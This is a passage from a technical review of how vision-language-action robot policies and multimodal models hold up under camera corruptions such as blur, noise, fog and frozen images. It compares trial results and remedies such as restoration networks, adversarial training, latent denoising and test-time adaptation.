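Frozen images also led to more dangerous failures than black ones. When the wrist camera was black from the start, π0.5 knocked or pushed other objects in 5.3% of 150 attempts and never pressed on anything with sustained high force. When the image was frozen, it knocked or pushed other objects in 42.7% of attempts and pressed with sustained high force in 36.0%. Success rates alone can fail to show this kind of risk. In *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026), dust and lens effects reduced docking success less for a vision-language-action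 policy than for a conventional modular system, but the policy touched hazards more often.

### Trials on physical robots

Physical trials are slow, so most success rates are based on 10 to 40 attempts. Suh and colleagues had a WidowX arm put a block in a bowl. Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations*, used a Piper arm for two tasks with a cube and a cup. Fu and colleagues gave a two-armed Astribot S1 four tasks, including pouring water and packing a doll. All three groups tested versions of π0.5. The counts for Fu and colleagues were calculated from their published percentages.

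| Trial | Normal images | Condition | Changed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 10 of 10 | scene camera black | 9 of 10 |
| | | scene camera frozen | 5 of 10 |
| | | wrist camera black | 0 of 10 |
| | | wrist camera frozen | 0 of 10 |
| Fang and colleagues | 40 of 40 | motion blur added by software | 3 of 40 |
| | | dim room, noise added by software | 0 of 40 |
| Fu and colleagues | 33 of 40 | oil on the lens | 25 of 40 |
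| | | plastic cover on the lens | 21 of 40 |
| | | blur added by software | 68 of 120 |
| | | noise added by software | 25 of 120 |

A result of 9 in 10 is compatible with a true success rate of about 60% to 98%, so only the large differences are reliable. Success also doesn't mean the robot worked safely. In two of the nine successful attempts with a black scene camera, the WidowX arm touched something other than its target.

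In *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026) tested another version of π0.5 on a Franka arm, with 25 attempts per condition. Near-darkness raised the failure rate by 96 percentage points, fog by 56, blur by 24 and a distracting object by 4. The darkness and the object were real, while software added the fog and blur.

Losing the wrist camera was worse than losing the scene camera in both simulation and physical trials. The type of corruption that did the most harm was less consistent. In Sobolewski and colleagues' simulations, π0.5 was sensitive mainly to blur, but on the Franka arm darkness and fog did more damage. The corruption strengths differed between the two settings, so this doesn't show that simulation ranks corruptions wrongly.

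Darkness may be especially hard to simulate. In Fang and colleagues' tests, π0.5 succeeded in at least 8 of 10 attempts when software darkened the images to about 28% of their brightness and added noise. It always failed in a physically dim room with similar added noise. The room may simply have been darker than the edited images, but Zhai et al. (2026) point out in *E-VLA* that a camera in low light collects a weaker signal relative to its own noise. Darkening a well-lit picture afterwards doesn't reproduce that loss.

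Results on noise also conflict. Fu and colleagues found it the most harmful condition, whereas Fang and colleagues found that even their strongest noise barely changed π0.5's planned movements. Fang's noise had a standard deviation of at most 25 on a scale of 0 to 255, which may be much weaker than Fu's. The image size at which each group added the noise could also matter, since shrinking an image averages some noise away.

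### Does a robust backbone make a robust policy?

A robust vision-language model doesn't seem to be enough to make a robot policy robust. OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA all build on the same vision-language model, yet their success rates under blur and fog in LIBERO-Plus were 19.3%, 76.7% and 25.3%. The three policies differ in their cameras, their robot training and how they generate movements, so these choices must matter a great deal.

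Robot training can also damage the backbone, much as ordinary fine-tuning can make CLIP forget. In *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), training on robot data reduced Qwen3-VL's score on POPE, a yes-or-no test about objects in photographs, from 88.87% to 0.04%. Mixing in an equal amount of general question-answering data did not prevent the damage. However, a score near zero may mean that the model stopped giving usable answers, even if its encoder still recognises the objects. *MAPS* (2025) cites more direct evidence that robot training degrades an encoder's features. Depth maps computed from DINOv2's features lost most of their detail after the training.

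*How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It tested how well a backbone's features identify similar situations in recorded demonstrations, whose movements a robot could then copy. Robot training made this retrieval more successful on LIBERO-Plus for seven of eight policies, by 5 to 37 points. Features can evidently become more useful for a robot's tasks while the model loses its general abilities. The exception was π0, whose retrieval success on the original LIBERO tasks fell from 86.9% to 17.9%. However, the complete π0 policy succeeded on 94.2% of LIBERO tasks in Fei and colleagues' tests, so a policy may still be able to use features that work poorly for retrieval.

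In four of nine cases, retrieval with the fine-tuned backbone did better on LIBERO-Plus than the complete policy. For those policies, some of the performance loss must come from the part after the backbone, which generates movements.

### Remedies tried on robots

**Training on varied scenes.** Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 successful runs with altered scenes and images. Its success rate on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5% overall, and from 55.6% to 92.8% under camera changes. The training included every kind of change in the test except changed starting poses, though with different settings. Success with changed starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

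Narrower training can do harm elsewhere. In *VLA-Retain* (2026), training for changed camera positions made four of five policies less successful under sensor noise.

StableVLA replaces VLA-Adapter's projector with one designed to suppress feature channels that vary independently of the rest. With no corrupted images in training, this raised the success rate in simulation from 40% to 67% at corruption severity 5. Fu and colleagues conclude that the projector is a major source of fragility. The gain shows that the projector's design affects robustness, but the new projector could be compensating for damage that began in the encoder.

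The StableVLA paper also claims that its model beats π0.5 under physical corruptions. On the Astribot, StableVLA lost less of its clean success, but it started from a much lower level, succeeding in 24 of 40 clean attempts against 33 of 40 for π0.5. π0.5 still succeeded more often with oil on the lens (25 times against 20) and with the plastic cover (21 against 19). StableVLA succeeded more often only under digital noise, in 40 of 120 attempts against 25 for π0.5.

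Fang and colleagues added a small network that restores camera images before they reach an unchanged π0.5. On the Piper arm, success rose from 3 to 35 of 40 attempts under motion blur, and from 0 to 33 of 40 in a dim room with image noise. Restoring both camera images took 1.3 milliseconds, about 1% of the time π0.5 takes to plan the robot's movements. The network was trained on synthetic versions of these corruptions, using recordings of the same robot's tasks, so its success on a new robot or with a dirty lens is uncertain.

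Restoring images can also remove useful detail. A restoration network by Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues raised π0.5's success rate in simulation from 2% to 87% when black lines covered half the image, but lowered it from 87% to 79% under pixel noise. The network also lowered the success rate of SmolVLA, a weaker policy, from 43% to 33% on clean LIBERO images.

To prepare π0.5 for losing a camera, Suh and colleagues trained it with one camera's picture blacked out in 20% of the examples. This also helped with frozen images, raising simulated success from 2.7% to 53.0% for the scene camera and from 0% to 30.0% for the wrist camera. A second method needs no retraining and replaces the faulty camera's features with their average over normal images. When the scene camera's image was black, this method raised success from 22.7% to 64.7%, but the share of attempts in which the arm disturbed other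 objects also rose, from 6.7% to 13.3%.

Sobolewski and colleagues trained a monitor to estimate, from the current image, the risk of failure and how much that risk would fall if each corruption were removed. On the Franka arm, its average estimates were within 3 points of the measured effects. General multimodal models were good at detecting corruptions but poor at judging their effect on the policy. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a nearly harmless distracting object a responsibility score of 0.35 out of 1.

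The monitor can stop the arm before an attempt fails, but it detects only the corruptions in its training data and is much less useful when the images are clean. In simulation with corrupted images, it ranked failed attempts by OpenVLA above successful ones about 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With clean images, it did so between 49% and 72% of the time, depending on the point in the attempt.

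## Trials of training and test-time remedies

Remedies for multimodal models can clean the image before the model receives it, change how the model is trained, or adjust the model during use. Some, like the restoration network that Fang and colleagues trained for a robot's cameras, learn from the same kinds of damage that the tests contain. For all three types of remedy, a gain on a corruption seen in training is weaker evidence of robustness than a gain on a new one.

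### Restoring the image first

The simplest remedy is to clean up the picture without changing the model. *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* tested five ready-made restoration networks. NAFNet (for noise and blur) and MWFormer (for snow and fog) predict the clean picture directly. SUPIR, DiffBIR and DA-CLIP are diffusion models, which generate a picture in many small steps and can fill in convincing detail that the damaged picture lacks.

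The table shows the scores of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on TextVQA, where it scored 77.9% with clean images.

| Corruption | Not restored (%) | NAFNet or MWFormer (%) | Diffusion model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 65.5 | 69.3 | 38.3 |
| Motion blur | 61.4 | 70.3 | 38.3 |
| Defocus blur | 54.2 | 53.9 | 40.4 |
| Snow | 64.6 | 65.4 | 49.0 |
| Fog | 73.7 | 73.6 | 51.8 |

NAFNet recovered about half of the accuracy that one model lost to motion blur, but none of what it lost to defocus blur. With NAFNet, the other three models in the test gained 2 to 9 points under motion blur and at most 0.03 points under defocus blur. NAFNet probably failed on defocus blur because it learned deblurring from GoPro, a collection of scenes with movement.

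The diffusion models lowered Qwen's score by 14 to 27 points compared with leaving the images damaged. They may have turned blurred letters into sharp but wrong ones. LLaVA-1.5 lost less, falling from 56.5% to 50.4% on noisy images, perhaps because it shrinks every picture to 336 pixels and already misses much of the small print.

The researchers conclude that restoration networks are designed to make images look good to people, not to provide what a multimodal model needs. The TextVQA results support this for diffusion models, but some of the other evidence appears to result from a software fault. On ScienceQA questions with images, Qwen scored 75% to 78% with corrupted pictures and 0.00% with restored ones, for every corruption and network. Even random guessing would get some multiple-choice questions right, so probably either the restored files failed to load or the scoring program could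 not read the answers.

The MMMU results have a similar problem. LLaVA-1.5 scored 31.0 on all five sets of pictures restored by NAFNet or MWFormer, and 33.1 on all five restored by diffusion models. Pictures with such different damage are very unlikely to produce identical scores. On MathVista, fog alone did not lower Qwen's score, but the score fell from 61.6% to 48.8% after MWFormer processed the foggy pictures, so those results also need checking.

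### Encoders trained against attacks

Adversarial training exposes a model to the most harmful small change that an attacker could make to each training image. With image x, correct output y, loss L and model weights θ, it solves

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

A typical ε is 4/255, so no pixel value changes by more than 4 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. An encoder that learns to ignore such small changes might also ignore noise or compression, although the changes do not include fog or blur.

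*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* tested LLaVA-1.5 with several adversarially trained encoders. FARE fine-tunes the original CLIP to resist attacks while keeping its features close to CLIP's. AdvXLCLIP-L was trained on web images and text, with attacked images used throughout. The table shows how much captioning scores fell between corruption severities 1 and 5, so it leaves out any harm done at severity 1. The means were calculated from the published figures.

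| Corruption | Ordinary CLIP (%) | FARE (%) | AdvXLCLIP-L (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced contrast | 31.2 | 94.0 | 94.9 |
| Fog | 14.5 | 84.3 | 60.8 |
| Defocus blur | 26.6 | 61.4 | 47.5 |
| Glass blur | 58.9 | 70.1 | 51.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 33.9 | 55.7 | 31.2 |
| Elastic stretching | 33.6 | 32.6 | 23.7 |
| JPEG compression | 10.7 | 7.7 | 3.0 |
| Mean of 15 corruptions | 24.3 | 51.6 | 35.7 |

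The researchers describe their preferred encoders as more robust to corruptions than other adversarially trained ones, and these averages support that, but the ordinary CLIP encoder had the smallest average fall. On VQAv2, ordinary CLIP and AdvXLCLIP-L were much closer, with mean falls of 12.7% and 13.9%.

The collapse under reduced contrast may result from the training. If contrast falls to a twentieth of its original level, an edge of 80 brightness steps shrinks to 4, and the encoder has learned to ignore differences of that size. JPEG compression mostly adds small errors while the main edges stay strong, which is closer to what the encoder was trained on.

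These encoders also lower accuracy on clean images. On TextVQA, LLaVA scored 42.9% with ordinary CLIP, 39.0% with AdvXLCLIP-L and 31.0% with FARE. All three encoders are the same size, so adversarial training adds compute during training but not during use. Adversarial training is therefore a poor general remedy for fog or low contrast, though the large-scale version may suit images degraded mainly by heavy compression.

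### Corrupting the image tokens during training

*Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* leaves the vision encoder frozen and damages its output after the projector. During fine-tuning, software adds noise to about 10% of the image tokens and replaces another 2% with a blank marker. A noisy version of token z is

z̃ = (1 − τ) z + τ ε

where ε is random noise and τ is a random strength between 0 and 0.15. The more prominent parts of the picture get noise and the less prominent ones get the blank marker, because a language model reads its tokens in order and can't use later parts of the picture to reconstruct a missing one.

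During training, a small extra network predicts the encoder's clean features from a middle layer of the language model. Training rewards the model for matching each clean feature, preserving the similarities between parts of the picture, and keeping different parts distinguishable. The extra network isn't needed after training, so answering takes no longer than before.

The training did not include corrupted images. The researchers tested the models on images with noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage, and compared them with models trained the same way but without latent denoising. The table gives averages over ten question sets at severity 5, calculated from the published scores.

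| Images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, latent denoising (%) | LLaVA-1.5, ordinary (%) | LLaVA-1.5, latent denoising (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.9 | 77.7 | 52.5 | 53.4 |
| Noise | 49.1 | 52.0 | 45.9 | 48.2 |
| Blur | 49.2 | 51.9 | 43.8 | 46.0 |
| Weather | 66.3 | 69.5 | 48.3 | 50.8 |
| Digital | 59.3 | 62.5 | 47.2 | 49.5 |

Latent denoising raised both models' accuracy on every question set under every corruption family. The gains under noise were no larger than those under weather effects, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on the noise added to tokens resembling the noise added to images.

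Latent denoising recovered only 3 of the roughly 27 points that the ordinarily trained Qwen model lost to noise. It also raised clean accuracy by 1.8 points, so the gap between clean and noisy accuracy shrank by only about 1 point. Reading remained very poor under noise. On TextVQA, Qwen with ordinary training scored 81.8% on clean images and 34.1% on noisy ones, and latent denoising raised the noisy score to 36.5%.

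### Adding captions to the training questions

Another method gives the model practice with text that repeats part of the picture's content. Ryan, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning*, start from a division of the information that an image and a text provide about the correct answer:

I(image, text; answer) = R + U_image + U_text + S

R is information that the image and text both provide, each U is information that only one of them provides, and S is information that appears only when the two are combined. The answer to the question "What animal is on the bench?" is only in the image. Adding the caption "A cat is asleep on a bench" to the question moves that information into R. A model that learns to use such overlaps might rely on whichever source is clearer.

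In its full form, the method captions only training examples where U_image is the largest part. Estimating the parts requires a fixed list of possible answers, so for general training Ryan and colleagues instead captioned 25% or 50% of about 984,000 examples. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, wrote these captions, so the method was not strictly self-captioning in this test.

The headline result is a 38.3% reduction in errors caused by the image, averaged over three SmolVLM models with captions on half of the examples. The test used HallusionBench, which contains misleading or altered pictures rather than noisy or blurred ones. For the largest model, image errors fell from 349 to 156, but language errors rose from 64 to 71 and errors involving both rose from 275 to 404. Total errors fell by about 8%, from 688 to 631, so most of the reduction in image errors was a change in the type of error.

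The method was also inconsistent across models. When half of the examples had captions, errors from the image fell by 37% for the 4-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision model but rose by 24% for the 8-billion-parameter one.

Ryan and colleagues tested image corruption separately by adding three kinds of noise to pictures from GQA, with no noisy pictures in the training. They report relative changes in accuracy, which the last two columns below convert to accuracy at the strongest noise.

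| Model | Clean, no captions (%) | Clean, half captioned (%) | Noisy, no captions (%) | Noisy, half captioned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM-256M | 29.8 | 31.1 | 26.8 | 28.9 |
| SmolVLM-500M | 31.7 | 28.9 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| SmolVLM-2.2B | 39.7 | 39.7 | 35.8 | 36.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-4B | 33.3 | 35.8 | 33.1 | 35.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 37.2 | 38.3 | 35.2 | 36.3 |

Under strong noise, accuracy rose by 1 to 2 points for four of the five models and fell by 2.5 points for the other. The two LLaVA models gained about as much on clean images as on noisy ones, so noise still lowered their accuracy by about as much as before.

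Relative change in accuracy can make a worse model look better. With captions on a quarter of the examples, the 4-billion-parameter model scored only 28.6% on clean images and about 31% under the strongest noise. Both scores were below the untreated model's 33%, yet the 9% relative rise makes it look exceptionally robust.

The effects on other tasks were large and irregular. With a quarter of the examples captioned, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 16.7 to 32.7 on MathVista but fell from 43.0 to 27.2 on TextVQA. With half captioned, its TextVQA score was back up to 42.6. These swings suggest that differences of a point or two on noisy pictures could come from chance variation in training.

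### Describing the damage or redrawing the picture

According to Tang and colleagues, Robust-R1 writes out what kind of corruption an image has and how it affects the image's meaning before answering. This makes the reasoning easy to inspect, but they object that a written description can't restore lost visual detail. The failure of text-only training in CLEAR also suggests this. Li, Zhu and colleagues swapped the reasoning of models that rate image quality and found that it had little effect on the answers, so a written account of the damage may have little effect too.

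Tang and colleagues' own model, Robust-U1, makes a repaired picture and then looks at both versions. They built it from Bagel in three stages:

1. **Learning to repair.** Bagel receives a corrupted picture and a request to recover the clean one. It learns to produce the clean picture by removing noise from a compressed representation of it.
2. **Improving the repairs.** The model makes several repairs of each picture, and reinforcement learning favours those that score best on two rewards.
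3. **Answering questions.** The model receives the corrupted picture, the repaired picture and the question, and learns to write a chain of reasoning that ends in the correct answer.

One reward in the second stage is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small patches in the repaired and clean pictures. The other compares their meaning, using the cosine similarity between their CLIP vectors:

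reward = exp( −α (1 − cos(v_repaired, v_clean)) )

where α sets how quickly the reward falls as the vectors move apart. For example, with α = 5, a similarity of 0.9 gives a reward of about 0.61.

Both rewards could miss a small but important mistake. If the model repairs a blurred receipt but changes one digit of the total, nearly every patch still matches and the CLIP vector hardly changes. With the corrupted picture as a second input, the model could detect that the original digit was unreadable. Testing whether it does would require changing a detail in the repaired picture and checking which version the answer follows.

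Tang and colleagues report that Robust-U1 outperforms earlier robust models at every corruption strength on R-Bench, and that it has only small losses when they add synthetic corruptions to three general question sets. The first training stage used ImageNet-C, so the model had already been trained on the standard types of noise, blur, weather and digital damage. R-Bench is a better test of new damage than the question sets because it includes pairs of photographs taken in good and bad conditions, although some of its software-made damage resembles ImageNet-C's.

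CLEAR's similar repair training gained about 5 points under heavy corruption, more than latent denoising did, but the models and tests differ. Robust-U1 also has to generate a whole picture before it answers, which adds time for every image, while latent denoising does not.

### Adapting the model during use

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model on the images it meets in use, without knowing the right answers. A common way to do this is entropy minimisation, which makes the model more certain of its own predictions. If p_k is the probability of answer k, the loss is the entropy

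H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

This is BENCH-C's measure of uncertainty without the scaling. The method relies on the observation that models tend to be more certain when they are right. But nothing in the formula refers to the correct answer, and its effect on each answer's raw score z_k shows the danger:

−∂H/∂z_k = p_k ( log p_k + H )

A small step that reduces the entropy H of a model's prediction raises the score of every answer with a probability above e^(−H) and lowers the rest. Suppose CLIP assigns 60% to "dog" and 40% to "wolf" for a foggy photograph of a wolf. H is then 0.67 and the threshold is about 51%, so the step makes "dog" more likely and "wolf" less likely. Repeated steps would make CLIP confident in the wrong answer.

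Severe corruption makes this more likely because most first guesses are wrong. At severity 5 on ImageNet-C, zero-shot CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder is right only about a quarter of the time. Adaptation can still help because the model uses the same weights for every image, so a change that corrects a shift common to many images may also correct some wrong guesses. It can also fail completely, because a model that confidently gives every image the same label has an entropy of zero.

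The results for CLIP are also mixed. The two adaptation methods that Kim and colleagues built on scored about 1 and 6 points higher than the figure Maharana and colleagues reported for unadapted CLIP, though the test conditions may have differed. Both methods still misclassified most images.

Other methods try not to rely on certainty alone. BATCLIP adapts both the text and image encoders. Corruption makes image vectors bunch together, so Mint, by Bao and colleagues, pushes apart the average image vectors of the classes the model has guessed. These guesses can also be wrong, but averaging over many images should reduce the effect of a few errors.

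VQ-TTT, the method proposed in the same study as the restoration tests, applies entropy minimisation to multimodal models. It first changes how sharp the picture is:

v′ = (1 + b) v − b (v * K_σ)

Here v * K_σ is picture v blurred with a Gaussian of width σ. A positive b sharpens the picture and a negative b blurs it. The method learns b and σ, together with about 100,000 LoRA parameters in the first two layers of the image encoder, by minimising the entropy of the model's answer. Because this requires no labelled examples, the method could choose a different sharpness for each task without them, but it could also choose the sharpness that makes the model most certain of a wrong answer.

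The published test is weak evidence about corruption because its starting scores match those for clean images. VQ-TTT raised LLaVA-1.5's score by 0.3 to 2.7 points on the main question sets and LLaVA-1.6's by 0.1 to 1.0. The largest gain was on MMMU, where LLaVA-1.5 rose from 28.7 to 31.4, but it had scored 31.0 and 33.1 on that set in the doubtful restoration runs. The researchers state that robustness scores rose by up to 8.6%, but the 8.6 in their results table is a drop from 316.4 to 307.9 on the reasoning part of the MME benchmark.

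### New corruptions and simpler training

The remedies that most clearly improved performance on new corruptions improved it only modestly. Latent denoising is the most convincing because it improved performance on every family of corruption without training on any of them, but it recovered only a small part of the loss. Larger gains mostly come from remedies trained on the same kind of damage used in the test, such as NAFNet with motion blur. Fei and colleagues found a similar pattern with robots, where training on varied scenes helped far more with the camera changes it included than with the starting poses it left out.

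It is therefore important to compare elaborate methods with simply adding corrupted pictures to the training data. In Hwang and colleagues' tests, the ImageNet-21K classifier trained with the AugReg augmentation recipe did about 8 points better on ImageNet-C than the one trained without it. That is more than the average gains from latent denoising, although AugReg includes some changes similar to those in the test and may also raise clean accuracy. The evidence is less favourable for multimodal models. Training the projector on corrupted images helped very little in *Beyond Feature Fidelity*, though the corruptions there did little harm to begin with.

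The main results for latent denoising and self-captioning compare each method with ordinary training on clean images, so it is unclear whether plain augmentation would have done as well. In a fair trial, the experimenter would start every version from the same model and use the same images and amount of training. They would train one version on clean images, another on randomly corrupted copies, and a third with the method being tested. They would also exclude some whole families of corruption, such as weather effects, from all training and report accuracy on those separately.

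The trial should also include remedies that keep a model from losing abilities it already has. Averaging the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, as in WiSE-FT, adds no computation at inference. Training a model to decline to answer may be more valuable than any repair when the image no longer contains the answer. A developer who knows what is wrong with the images should probably start with a simpler remedy, either training on examples of that damage or using a restoration network made for it, and check the result on clean images and on text before deployment.
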